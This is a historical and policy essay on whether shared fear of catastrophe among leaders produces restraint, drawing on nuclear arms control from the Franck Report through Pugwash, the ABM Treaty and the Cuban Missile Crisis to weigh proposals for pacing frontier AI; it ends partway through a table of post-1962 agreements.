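# Does Shared Fear of Catastrophe Among Leaders Lead to Restraint in AI?

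## What does it mean to say that shared fear produces restraint?

In May 2023 the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the statement. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. He said the world had "successfully cooperated" to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and asked for the same effort on AI.

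The comparison assumes that leaders who come to fear the same catastrophe will accept limits they would otherwise refuse. Leaders here are the small elite of heads of government, senior officials, company heads and top scientists whose choices set the course of a technology. Shared fear means that leaders on both sides of a rivalry fear the technology itself could bring catastrophe to everyone. Fear that the rival will get ahead is different, and may make leaders less willing to accept limits. Restraint means not doing, or doing more slowly, something that one could do and would gain from, so scrapping a missile that a government no longer wants doesn't count.

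Nuclear history supports the claim less plainly than Hendrycks suggested. The conversations before 1945 did not prevent the bomb, and the American and Soviet arsenals grew to more than 60,000 weapons at their height, according to Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). Still, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Washington and Moscow signed a series of treaties limiting their forces. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026 with no successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records. Kroenig and Marine point out in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (2026) that the world now has no enforceable constraints on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s.

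Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. Governments are especially concerned with these models because their abilities may threaten public safety. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, with decreasing human involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), blames it for a drastic acceleration in AI progress since about the summer of 2026. Pacing is his word for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work and outside checks can keep up. Arms control is an older term for the limits that rivals place on their weapons while remaining rivals, either by treaty or by informal understanding.

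### Five links that can each fail

Between a frightened leader and a limit that holds, five things have to be true:

1. The fear is sincere.
2. People on both sides of the rivalry hold it.
3. Each side knows that the other holds it.
4. The people who hold it have the power to act.
5. Someone can write down a limit and check that the parties keep it.

Leaders' sincerity is in doubt because they can benefit from raising alarm. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused his company of hype and of seeking rules that would serve its own interests. Warnings that harm the speaker are better evidence of sincere fear. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the scientific work on the atomic bomb, campaigned so hard for controls on it that the US government took away his security clearance. His case also shows that sincerity alone achieves little, since losing his clearance moved him further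 from the people who made the decisions.

If only one side is afraid, the other has every reason to press ahead, and this worry can keep even someone who strongly fears the technology from supporting restraint. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January 2026 Amodei already considered AI an existential risk, yet thought slowing down fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he had changed his mind. But in the essay arguing for a slower pace, he also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China, and Beijing called his plan a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. That response does not show whether Chinese officials fear AI. They may fear it a good deal and still have seen this particular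 plan as a move against China.

Two frightened governments cannot rely on each other's fear unless each knows that the other is afraid. The full condition is common knowledge: everyone believes something, knows that the others believe it, and knows that the others know this. One aim of the 2023 statement from Hendrycks's organisation was "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the severe risks seriously, according to the preamble quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*. Common knowledge is much harder to establish between governments than among the signatories of an open letter, because a rival may be pretending. NIPP (2026), published by a US defence-policy institute, claims that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, as the Soviets did. A reader who accepts that will see a Chinese warning about AI as an attempt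 to deceive. Acting first could make a government's concern more credible, because a pause in AI development requires a real sacrifice and is therefore harder to fake than a statement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls for an early pause in AI research and development, partly to "signal seriousness to China".

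The fear must also reach people who can act on it. Governments built the bomb and could limit it, but private companies build frontier AI, and Kissinger and Allison judged in 2023 that these companies were far ahead of any comparable government effort. A chief executive can slow his own company but not its competitors, and Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants among companies is legally difficult without government support.

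The limit itself also needs a definition and an inspector. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but AI capability has no obvious unit. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear inspection and describes definitions and mechanics as "really annoying (and critical)". One alternative is to count computer chips instead of measuring software, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews the arguments. Mauricio Baker thinks that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrate on hardware and the technical work starts early. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour hardware controls but warn that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. They add that a developer who releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, may undo much of what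 hardware controls achieve. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company.

### Levels of commitment

A politician who says a scare "led to an agreement" may mean anything from a joint declaration to a treaty with inspectors, so it helps to sort commitments by how strongly they bind those who make them.

| Level | Kind of commitment | Nuclear example |
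|---|---|---|
| 1 | A statement | The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which eleven signatories warned of the bomb |
| 2 | A standing dialogue or communication channel | US cooperation with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, on nuclear safety |
| 3 | A voluntary pledge | The informal US-Soviet understanding not to interfere with each other's surveillance |
| 4 | A legally binding duty, such as testing or reporting | Safeguards, the inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out |
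| 5 | A legally binding cap on what anyone may build, test or deploy, or how fast | New START's ceilings on US and Russian strategic forces |

People most often blur the line between duties (level 4) and caps (level 5). A duty to test or report produces information but leaves the decision about release with the company. Suppose a law requires a company to test whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to send the result to a regulator. Once the report arrives, the company has complied and may release the model the next day, unless the law also lets the regulator refuse. A law that gives the regulator that power works as a cap, even if its text mentions only testing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes both kinds in one outline for legislation. Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators are duties, while a speed limit on recursive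 self-improvement would be a cap. The incident-reporting hotline between the United States and China that he welcomes in the same essay belongs at level 2.

New START set a cap and provided the means of checking it. The Quincy Institute, writing before the treaty expired, observed that Russia and the United States had kept to the numerical limits even after the verification mechanisms stopped operating. A cap can therefore hold without verification, at least for a while. The same brief mentions accusations that Russia has violated nine arms agreements or commitments, so a signature at level 5 does not prove restraint.

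### Whether the nuclear comparison is apt

Kissinger and Allison made the fullest case for applying the lessons of nuclear weapons to AI. They argued that even enemies racing to build a weapon that could kill hundreds of millions discovered "islands of shared interests". Both superpowers wanted to keep the weapon from spreading to other states. Each also worried about rogue actors inside the other's borders, which gave both a reason to exchange information about security. Once neither could attack without bringing on its own destruction, each learned to limit itself and to persuade the other to do the same. On this basis, they proposed a private conversation about AI between the American and Chinese presidents, an advisory group of scientists from both countries, and eventually an international agency.

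In the same essay, Kissinger and Allison dismissed Elon Musk's 2023 call for a six-month pause, along with proposals to abolish AI or place it under a global body, as repeats of nuclear-era ideas that failed. They wrote that no great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might turn against its survival. The precedent they defended is therefore for managing weapons that both sides already have, and it gives little support to the hope that fear will stop a technology before it arrives. They also listed three ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons: companies lead its development, it is digital and hard to observe, and it advances too fast for lengthy negotiations.

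In a television interview reported in Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026), Amodei also recalled that, later in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had 10,000 nuclear missiles pointed at the other and, despite their differences, recognised that this was too many. He wanted talks with China on a "speed limit" for AI, and gave bioterrorism as an example of a danger that is in no government's interest. But the missile talks he had in mind began after both sides had built enormous arsenals, whereas a speed limit would have to come while the United States and China are still competing for the lead.

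Some critics reject arms control as a model for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the history of arms control "an inadequate model" and cites Anthropic's own concession that verification regimes like that of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles took decades to build, and that the world does not have that long. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, accepts that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences but suspects that treaties may be too slow for something that spreads so cheaply.

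Other sceptics have a more mixed view. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) sees value in the nuclear parallel, particularly the way Cold War rivals traded one reduction of risk for another. But he worries that leaders who talk of AI as an arms race conclude that whoever falls behind will lose great-power status, and so race harder. Vladimir Putin has encouraged Russia's AI industry by likening it to the Soviet nuclear programme after the 1940s. McNamara adds that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes did, which affects how far others will trust their warnings.

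Hatz examined 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the standard objections, including that AI has uses across the whole economy and that experts disagree about its dangers. She still defends the analogy because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what will not work, and makes ambitious proposals thinkable. These are persuasive reasons to study the bomb, but they do not settle whether fear restrained anyone. One objection in her review is relevant to that question, because several researchers contrast today's disagreement about AI with the unified response to Hiroshima. If they are right, the second link is weaker for AI than it was for the bomb. Still, Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, despite the agreement about the danger in 1945.

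### Other explanations for restraint

Suppose that leaders were frightened and that limits followed. Something else may have done the work.

Strategic interest is the obvious alternative explanation for restraint, and it is hard to tell apart from fear. By 1962 US intelligence estimated that, even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans. A president who holds back because of that estimate may be terrified, or he may simply have calculated that war was against the country's interest. But the two explanations predict different timing. If fear was the cause, limits should follow frightening events even when the balance of forces has not changed. If interest was the cause, limits should follow changes in that balance and exclude weapons that still offer an advantage. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, lean towards interest.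 They hold that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from it. Salib (2026) reasons about AI in the same way in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. He argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one.

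Public pressure could also explain a limit, since leaders who are not afraid themselves may give in to voters who are. Kissinger and Allison say that the superpowers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere to protect their citizens from fallout. If public pressure were the cause, we would expect more limits on hazards that people can see or breathe than on other hazards. The public fear that could create such pressure exists for AI. In a poll cited by the Center for AI Safety, 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future.

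Verification could also explain restraint, since leaders may have wanted limits for years and signed them only when satellites and inspectors could detect cheating. Kissinger and Allison make a similar point when they write that constraints emerged where it was feasible to see what the adversary was doing. New START's last years are some evidence against this explanation, because the limits held for a time without inspections, although the launchers could still be monitored by satellite.

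A more troubling possibility is that fear drives states to arm. Britain and France both built their own bombs even though they were close American allies under American protection. Perry World House describes a similar pattern today. Nuclear dangers have grown, and nuclear-armed states have responded with more deterrence, including a new American missile-defence programme and a larger French arsenal. Their leaders are presumably aware of the danger, but they are arming against the other side's weapons. Hendrycks saw the same pressure in AI. In Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event* in 2023, he attributed part of the extinction risk to the fact that "we're currently locked in an AI arms race". He later proposed, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a scheme that relies on fear of rivals. As Lawfare describes it, great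 powers would sabotage each other's AI projects rather than risk domination by one of them or a catastrophic loss of control. A government that slowed down under such a threat would be showing restraint even if it did not fear AI.

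## What did scientists' alarm about the bomb achieve?

Three times between 1945 and 1950, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb tried to limit what governments would do with it, and each time they failed. Accounts that credit scientists with slowing the arms race usually begin with the East-West conferences of the late 1950s. The earlier failures are a better test of whether alarm leads to limits, because the scientists involved understood the danger as well as anyone, and several of them advised the US government directly.

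### Three early defeats

On 1 June 1945, before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, President Truman's advisers on atomic policy, the Interim Committee, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton brought the news to the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the wartime bomb programme. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), scientists there responded by forming a committee under the Nobel laureate James Franck. Within ten days, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) had set out their objections in *The Franck Report*.

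The committee thought other countries might have bombs within ten years, and that only international control could stop the arms race that would follow. So it asked the government to treat the bomb as "a problem of long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Vaynman 2005) and to aim that policy at an agreement. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make other nations distrust any later American offer to give up the weapon. It suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead.

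The Chicago scientists lost partly because the Interim Committee had already made its recommendation. Their laboratory had also finished its main task, proving that a chain reaction and plutonium production were possible. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) notes that this gave them more time and distance for second thoughts than their colleagues elsewhere had. It also left them with little influence over what happened next. Secrecy kept them from appealing to the public, and a panel of senior physicists that included Oppenheimer told the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The Soviet Union needed only four years to build a bomb, compared with the ten that had been forecast.

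International control became American policy for a while. In March 1946 Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a senior public administrator, submitted a plan that Oppenheimer and other consultants had drafted. The consultants doubted that inspectors could police national atomic programmes. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that fuel a bomb, according to a history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant. Under this system, a government that began enriching uranium on its own would already be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

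Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. The drafters had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch added it. According to the US Department of Energy's history, OSTI's *International Control*, he insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Few officials have appealed to shared fear as openly as Baruch did on 14 June 1946, when he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" and that failure would condemn every man to be "the slave of fear". The Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes the speech and calls the plan revolutionary.

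Moscow would not give up its veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and it wanted the United States to abandon its bombs before any authority took charge. Washington meant to keep them until the controls were working, so each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's penalties, which Acheson and Lilienthal never accepted. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb, and the plan would have ended that effort while the Americans still had the weapon and the knowledge of how to make it. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts nuclear safeguards as part of the plan's legacy. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened 11 years after Baruch's speech and relies on the kind of inspection that the 1946 consultants had distrusted.

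After the first Soviet test, in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission began to consider a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners wrote that one such bomb would obliterate 100 square miles or more. They asked their panel of scientists, the General Advisory Committee (1949), for advice. The panel, chaired by Oppenheimer, met in Washington on 29 and 30 October and heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commission's intelligence staff. All eight members present then advised against building the weapon.

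In *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer (1949) and five colleagues argued that the "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage, since a hydrogen bomb could be as powerful as its makers liked, provided they could deliver it. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion that called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to tell the world that it would be wrong to begin developing such a weapon, and to invite other nations to pledge not to build one either. The panel argued that America's existing atomic bombs were enough to retaliate with if the Russians went ahead anyway.

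On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to proceed. By the usual account, he asked his advisers little more than whether the Russians could build one. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, places the decision in the context of the previous two years, when Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, Soviet forces blockaded Berlin and Mao's army captured Peking. Fear of the Soviet Union was stronger than fear of the bomb. The physicists were also divided. Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, had told Fermi in 1945 that scientists could not prevent such a weapon, only delay it by some years at most.

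York later judged that the panel's advice had been basically correct, but it was used against Oppenheimer at the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance. A lawyer made him confirm that he had put his name to the words "a super bomb should never be produced", according to the transcript in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. Unlike the Chicago scientists, Oppenheimer's panel had given its advice before the decision and through the proper channel. But the president wanted to know what the Soviet Union would do, and the panel could not tell him.

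### The manifesto of 1955

The United States developed hydrogen weapons quickly and in secret until an accident in March 1954 made them a public issue. An American test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, produced a much larger explosion than its designers expected. Radioactive fallout covered a Japanese fishing boat in supposedly safe waters, made the crew ill and killed one of them. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the accident drew worldwide attention to fallout, a hazard that scientists barely understood and officials insisted was small.

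Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and mathematician, decided that a warning would carry weight only if it came from both sides of the Cold War. He was a firm anti-communist, while his main collaborator, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist who led the World Federation of Scientific Workers, which opposed American nuclear weapons but not Soviet ones. Russell drafted the text so that people in either bloc could accept it, and kept the federation's name off it because the association would have discredited the appeal in the West, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. Albert Einstein agreed that the list of signatories should be politically balanced and signed shortly before he died. The final list was less balanced than they had hoped, since only one of the eleven signatories, Leopold Infeld, a Pole, lived in the Eastern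 bloc, and none was Soviet.

Russell presented the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Its closing resolution urges governments to realise "and to acknowledge publicly" that a world war cannot serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. The resolution sets no limit on weapons, though later writers often remember the manifesto as a call for disarmament, and Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, say that the signatories called for an end to the arms race and to nuclear tests. The request for a public acknowledgement was still shrewd, because it could have turned private fear into common knowledge.

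Newspapers around the world covered the manifesto, but governments kept building bombs. The Soviet Union tested a far more powerful type of hydrogen bomb that November, and Britain, where Russell and several other signatories lived, tested its own in 1957. Leaders had little to learn from the warning because, as Kraft, Nehring and Sachse point out, secret government studies had already shown them how catastrophic a war with hydrogen bombs would be. Relations between the blocs had also begun to improve before the manifesto. Stalin had died in 1953, disarmament talks had started in 1954, and the American and Soviet leaders met in Geneva later in July 1955, for the first time in ten years. This thaw made it possible for Soviet and Western scientists to meet, so better relations helped to produce the scientists' dialogue as well as resulting from it.

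### How Pugwash worked

The manifesto also called on scientists to meet. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including four from the Soviet Union, gathered in July 1957 on the industrialist Cyrus Eaton's estate in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The meeting became the first of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which still take place. The conferences gave scientists from the two blocs a standing dialogue, and AI scientists have since tried to create one too.

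A small Continuing Committee ran the organisation and decided whom to invite. Its founding members included Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime bomb programme for reasons of conscience, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written most of the Franck Report. Attendance grew to 175 by the London conference of 1962. Kraft and Sachse describe the meetings as somewhat like academic conferences, with papers circulated in advance and debate around a table, but also with banquets, walks on the beach and small rooms for private talks. Participants were not allowed to tell outsiders who had said what.

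Rotblat said that Pugwash participants came "representing nobody but ourselves". This meant a physicist could suggest a concession over dinner without committing anyone, whereas an official who did so would have made an offer that his government might have to defend or disown. Diplomats call such unofficial talks Track II and official ones Track I. In practice, the participants were not fully independent. They kept their national loyalties, and the Chinese and Soviet authorities tried to control what their delegates said. Americans were under pressure as well. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) mentions that some US delegates kept in close touch with the White House, and that the State Department at one point forbade members of an official advisory board to meet Soviet scientists separately through Pugwash.

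Pugwash's ideas reached Western and Soviet leaders by different routes. In Washington and London, the founders were outsiders whom officials distrusted, so they relied on better-connected colleagues. This became easier after the 1960 Moscow conference, when Western governments began to see the meetings as useful and to send their own advisers. Jerome Wiesner, who attended in Moscow, became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. The leading Soviet participants were already insiders. Aleksandr Topchiev, the first head of the Soviet delegation, was vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, which was involved in military research. Joseph Rotblat recalled in a 1994 interview that the Soviet delegates were very powerful people who took the meetings very seriously (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*).

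### The case against missile defence

Historians have traced the argument against anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) through this channel more closely than any other idea. ABMs are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The argument sounds strange at first because it treats protecting one's own cities as dangerous.

A missile defence that is weak against a full attack can work quite well against a damaged opponent, so in a crisis both governments have a reason to fire first. If each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200, a full attack gets 800 through. But if one side strikes first and destroys 750 of the other's warheads, only 250 remain to fire back, and the defence stops all but 50. The defence also encourages the arms race, because the opponent can offset it by building 200 more warheads, which is usually cheaper than building interceptors.

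American scientists worked this out at home and then tried to persuade the Soviets. But in January 1964, at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued that the Soviet Union should have missile defences, according to British Pugwash (2025). He was about to become head of the Soviet Pugwash group, which would make him the most important person to convince. The fullest reconstruction of what followed is a 2022 case study, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, which draws heavily on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. American scientists met Millionshchikov informally several times during 1964, and two of them later recalled that he had come round to their view by the end of the year. The scientists had met through the conferences, but much of the persuasion happened outside them.

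Persuading the Soviet government took longer. In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against ABMs to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, but Kosygin rejected the argument. The same year, a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a Pugwash conference, and news of their disagreement reached the political leadership. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash. The scientists also had personal and institutional ties to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, to Kosygin and to the commission that handled arms control. One participant worked for the KGB and could have reported directly to the leadership.

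Formal negotiations, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), opened in November 1969. In May 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. They cut this to one site each in 1974. The cap was legally binding, and neither side could defend its whole territory while the treaty lasted.

### How much credit the scientists deserve

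Evangelista made the strongest case for the scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), against a common view that it was negligible. He worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the foreign ministry. One of his best documents is a September 1972 report by Millionshchikov reviewing 15 years of Pugwash. According to slides published by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, Millionshchikov listed the ABM Treaty, the SALT I agreement, the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty among the agreements that had come out of Pugwash proposals. He was trying to justify continued support from his government, so he had every reason to exaggerate, but his readers could have known if he had invented the whole thing.

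Other participants gave similar accounts. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, wrote in Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, helped persuade their government after the talks of 1964. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms-Control Advisers* describes a letter from the 1980s in which a group of Soviet scientists told their American colleagues much the same, though they placed the persuasion in the late 1960s. These are the recollections of people who were proud of what they had done. They are good evidence that some Soviet scientists changed their minds, but weaker evidence about Brezhnev, who left no record of why he agreed.

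Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, gives scientists a large role, but mainly those in the United States. He traces the treaty to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share a theory of how the world works and what to do about it. He argues that American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control, the US government used it as the basis for negotiating, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. Pugwash was a "switchboard" that connected people. His account fits the missile-defence story well, since nobody at Pugwash invented the argument. It also suggests that support from scientists' own government, which the advisers of 1949 lacked, matters at least as much as friends abroad.

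Adler's account complicates the idea that fear produces restraint. Franck, Oppenheimer and Russell had all warned of a terrible danger, and their governments went on building nuclear weapons. The scientists who argued against ABMs were frightened too, but they told each government that ABMs would waste its money and make it less safe. Fear may explain why they spent years on the subject, but their argument would have made sense to an official who was not afraid.

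A more serious doubt, raised in the case study, is that Soviet leaders may have concluded by 1972 that their missile defences would never work. If so, signing the treaty was hardly restraint, because they gave up almost nothing and gained an arms control success that Brezhnev wanted for other reasons. The author considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view, in which Soviet leaders still had hopes for the technology and the scientists' warnings were crucial. Whichever is right, the author thinks the treaty itself did little to slow the arms race, because Soviet warhead numbers kept climbing after 1972.

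The Americans, too, had motives that had little to do with Pugwash. President Nixon's missile-defence programme had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, so he was trading away something that Congress might have taken from him. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) explains the treaty as the work of a coalition in which some hoped for disarmament, some wanted a stable balance, and others expected the limits to give their own country an advantage. The historian James Cameron notes that Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory, thought the 1972 agreements fitted his idea of stability well, but by 1985 complained that arms control had since "gone off the tracks". If both governments had really adopted a shared theory, it should have lasted longer.

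Critics at the time said Moscow was using Pugwash. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a staff study of the conferences, and some Western writers treated the scientists as unwitting tools of Soviet policy. In the early years the Soviet government did hope to use the meetings for propaganda, and it tried, with mixed success, to dictate what its delegates did. Pugwash's leaders worried enough about appearances to break with Eaton, whose anti-war campaigning struck many Americans as pro-Soviet. But the West seems to have influenced the East more than the reverse, as Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* concludes, and on missile defence the Soviet scientists adopted an American idea. Soviet hardliners even accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism. Moscow's close monitoring may even have helped, because officials read about the arguments they were trying to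 control.

Pugwash's own claims need similar caution. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1964) said there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a Soviet proposal at the United Nations in 1962, and pointed to how closely ideas at its conferences matched those at the official talks. But scientists and diplomats who follow the same negotiations will often arrive at the same ideas. Kubbig (1998), who studied records that earlier historians had neglected, calls the scientists "icebreakers" but also stresses the limits of what the conferences could do. Many of the relevant documents are still secret, and an informal channel leaves few traces when it works. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly.

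The scientists probably helped make the ABM Treaty possible, because Soviet leaders heard a reason to accept limits from people they trusted. But the treaty could probably have happened much more easily without the scientists than without two governments that already wanted a deal.

### How long it took

Agreements came slowly, even on the most generous view of the scientists' influence. The table shows the number of years from the two best-known warnings to the main nuclear treaties on Millionshchikov's list. All of these treaties set binding limits, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricts countries that had no bomb.

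| Agreement | Signed | Years after the Franck Report (1945) | Years after the Russell-Einstein Manifesto (1955) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 18 | 8 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 23 | 13 |
| Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 1971 | 26 | 16 |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I agreement on offensive missiles | 1972 | 27 | 17 |

Missile defence looks quicker if we count from the American scientists' talks with Millionshchikov in 1964, eight years before the treaty. That is probably the fairest measure of how fast one specific proposal could move through the channel. But it leaves out the seven years Pugwash had already spent building the contacts and trust that made those talks possible. The hydrogen bomb is not in the table because no nuclear power has ever agreed to give it up.

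The American stockpile grew from a few thousand warheads in 1955 to more than 31,000 in 1967, before any treaty limited missiles or defences against them. The ABM Treaty then lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller hostile states. Pugwash (2026) lists that withdrawal as the first in a series of losses that ended with the expiry of New START. The physicists' case against missile defence was still available in 2002, but Washington no longer thought the limit served its interests.

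## Did the fear felt in the Cuban Missile Crisis cause the treaties that followed?

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came closer to nuclear war than ever before, and the following August they signed a treaty that ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The order of events doesn't prove that the crisis caused the treaty, but the precedent now appears in arguments about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) draws on the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue for a new détente based on AI arms control. Scientists in the previous decade could only describe a catastrophe to officials who were more worried about the enemy, but during the Cuban Missile Crisis the leaders on both sides were themselves frightened in the same two weeks. The crisis is therefore the case in which shared fear was most likely to produce restraint.

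### What Kennedy and Khrushchev feared

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned from spy-plane photographs that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Six days later he announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove them. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October, in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to take American missiles out of Turkey.

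*The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison, 2022) reports that Kennedy told his brother during the crisis that the risk of nuclear war was between one in three and one in two. Historians have since settled on the same range and estimate that a war would have killed 100 million people (Harvard Gazette, 2007). Kennedy made his decisions believing the odds were roughly that high, although nobody can calculate them.

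Khrushchev described his own fear in a private letter to Kennedy on 26 October (Khrushchev, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*). He wrote that he had been through two wars and that neither leader would be able to stop a third once it began. He compared the crisis to a knotted rope. The harder the two of them pulled, the tighter the knot would become, until even the man who had tied it could not undo it. He also told Kennedy that he could see "you too are not devoid of a sense of anxiety" about the fate of the world. Each man now had some evidence that the other was afraid. Seven years earlier, Russell had asked governments in his manifesto to admit such fear.

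Khrushchev's letter was also a negotiating move, and in it he insisted that the missiles were purely defensive. What he told his own side is better evidence of his fear. *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (Cohen, 2015) quotes him warning other Soviet leaders that a clash "might turn into a big war", and telling the president of Czechoslovakia two days after the crisis that they had been on the verge of one. That December he said it would have been insane not to be scared.

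Events on 27 October gave Kennedy and Khrushchev good reason to doubt that they were in control. A Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval and killed the pilot. Another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The US Navy dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The journalist Michael Dobbs, interviewed for Connecticut Public's *On The Brink* (2008), concluded that by the end the two leaders were "pretty much on the same side", both looking for a way out.

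### The agreements

The two governments signed four agreements over the next ten years that people often trace back to the crisis.

| Agreement | Signed | Time after the crisis | Main terms | How the parties checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline agreement | June 1963 | 8 months | A direct link between Washington and Moscow | Nothing to check |
| Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | 9 months | No nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Each government's own instruments |
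| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | 5 years 8 months | States with the bomb will not pass it on; states without it will not acquire it | International inspectors, in the states without the bomb |
| SALT I interim agreement | May 1972 | 9 years 7 months | A five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles, on land and in submarines | Satellites and other national means |

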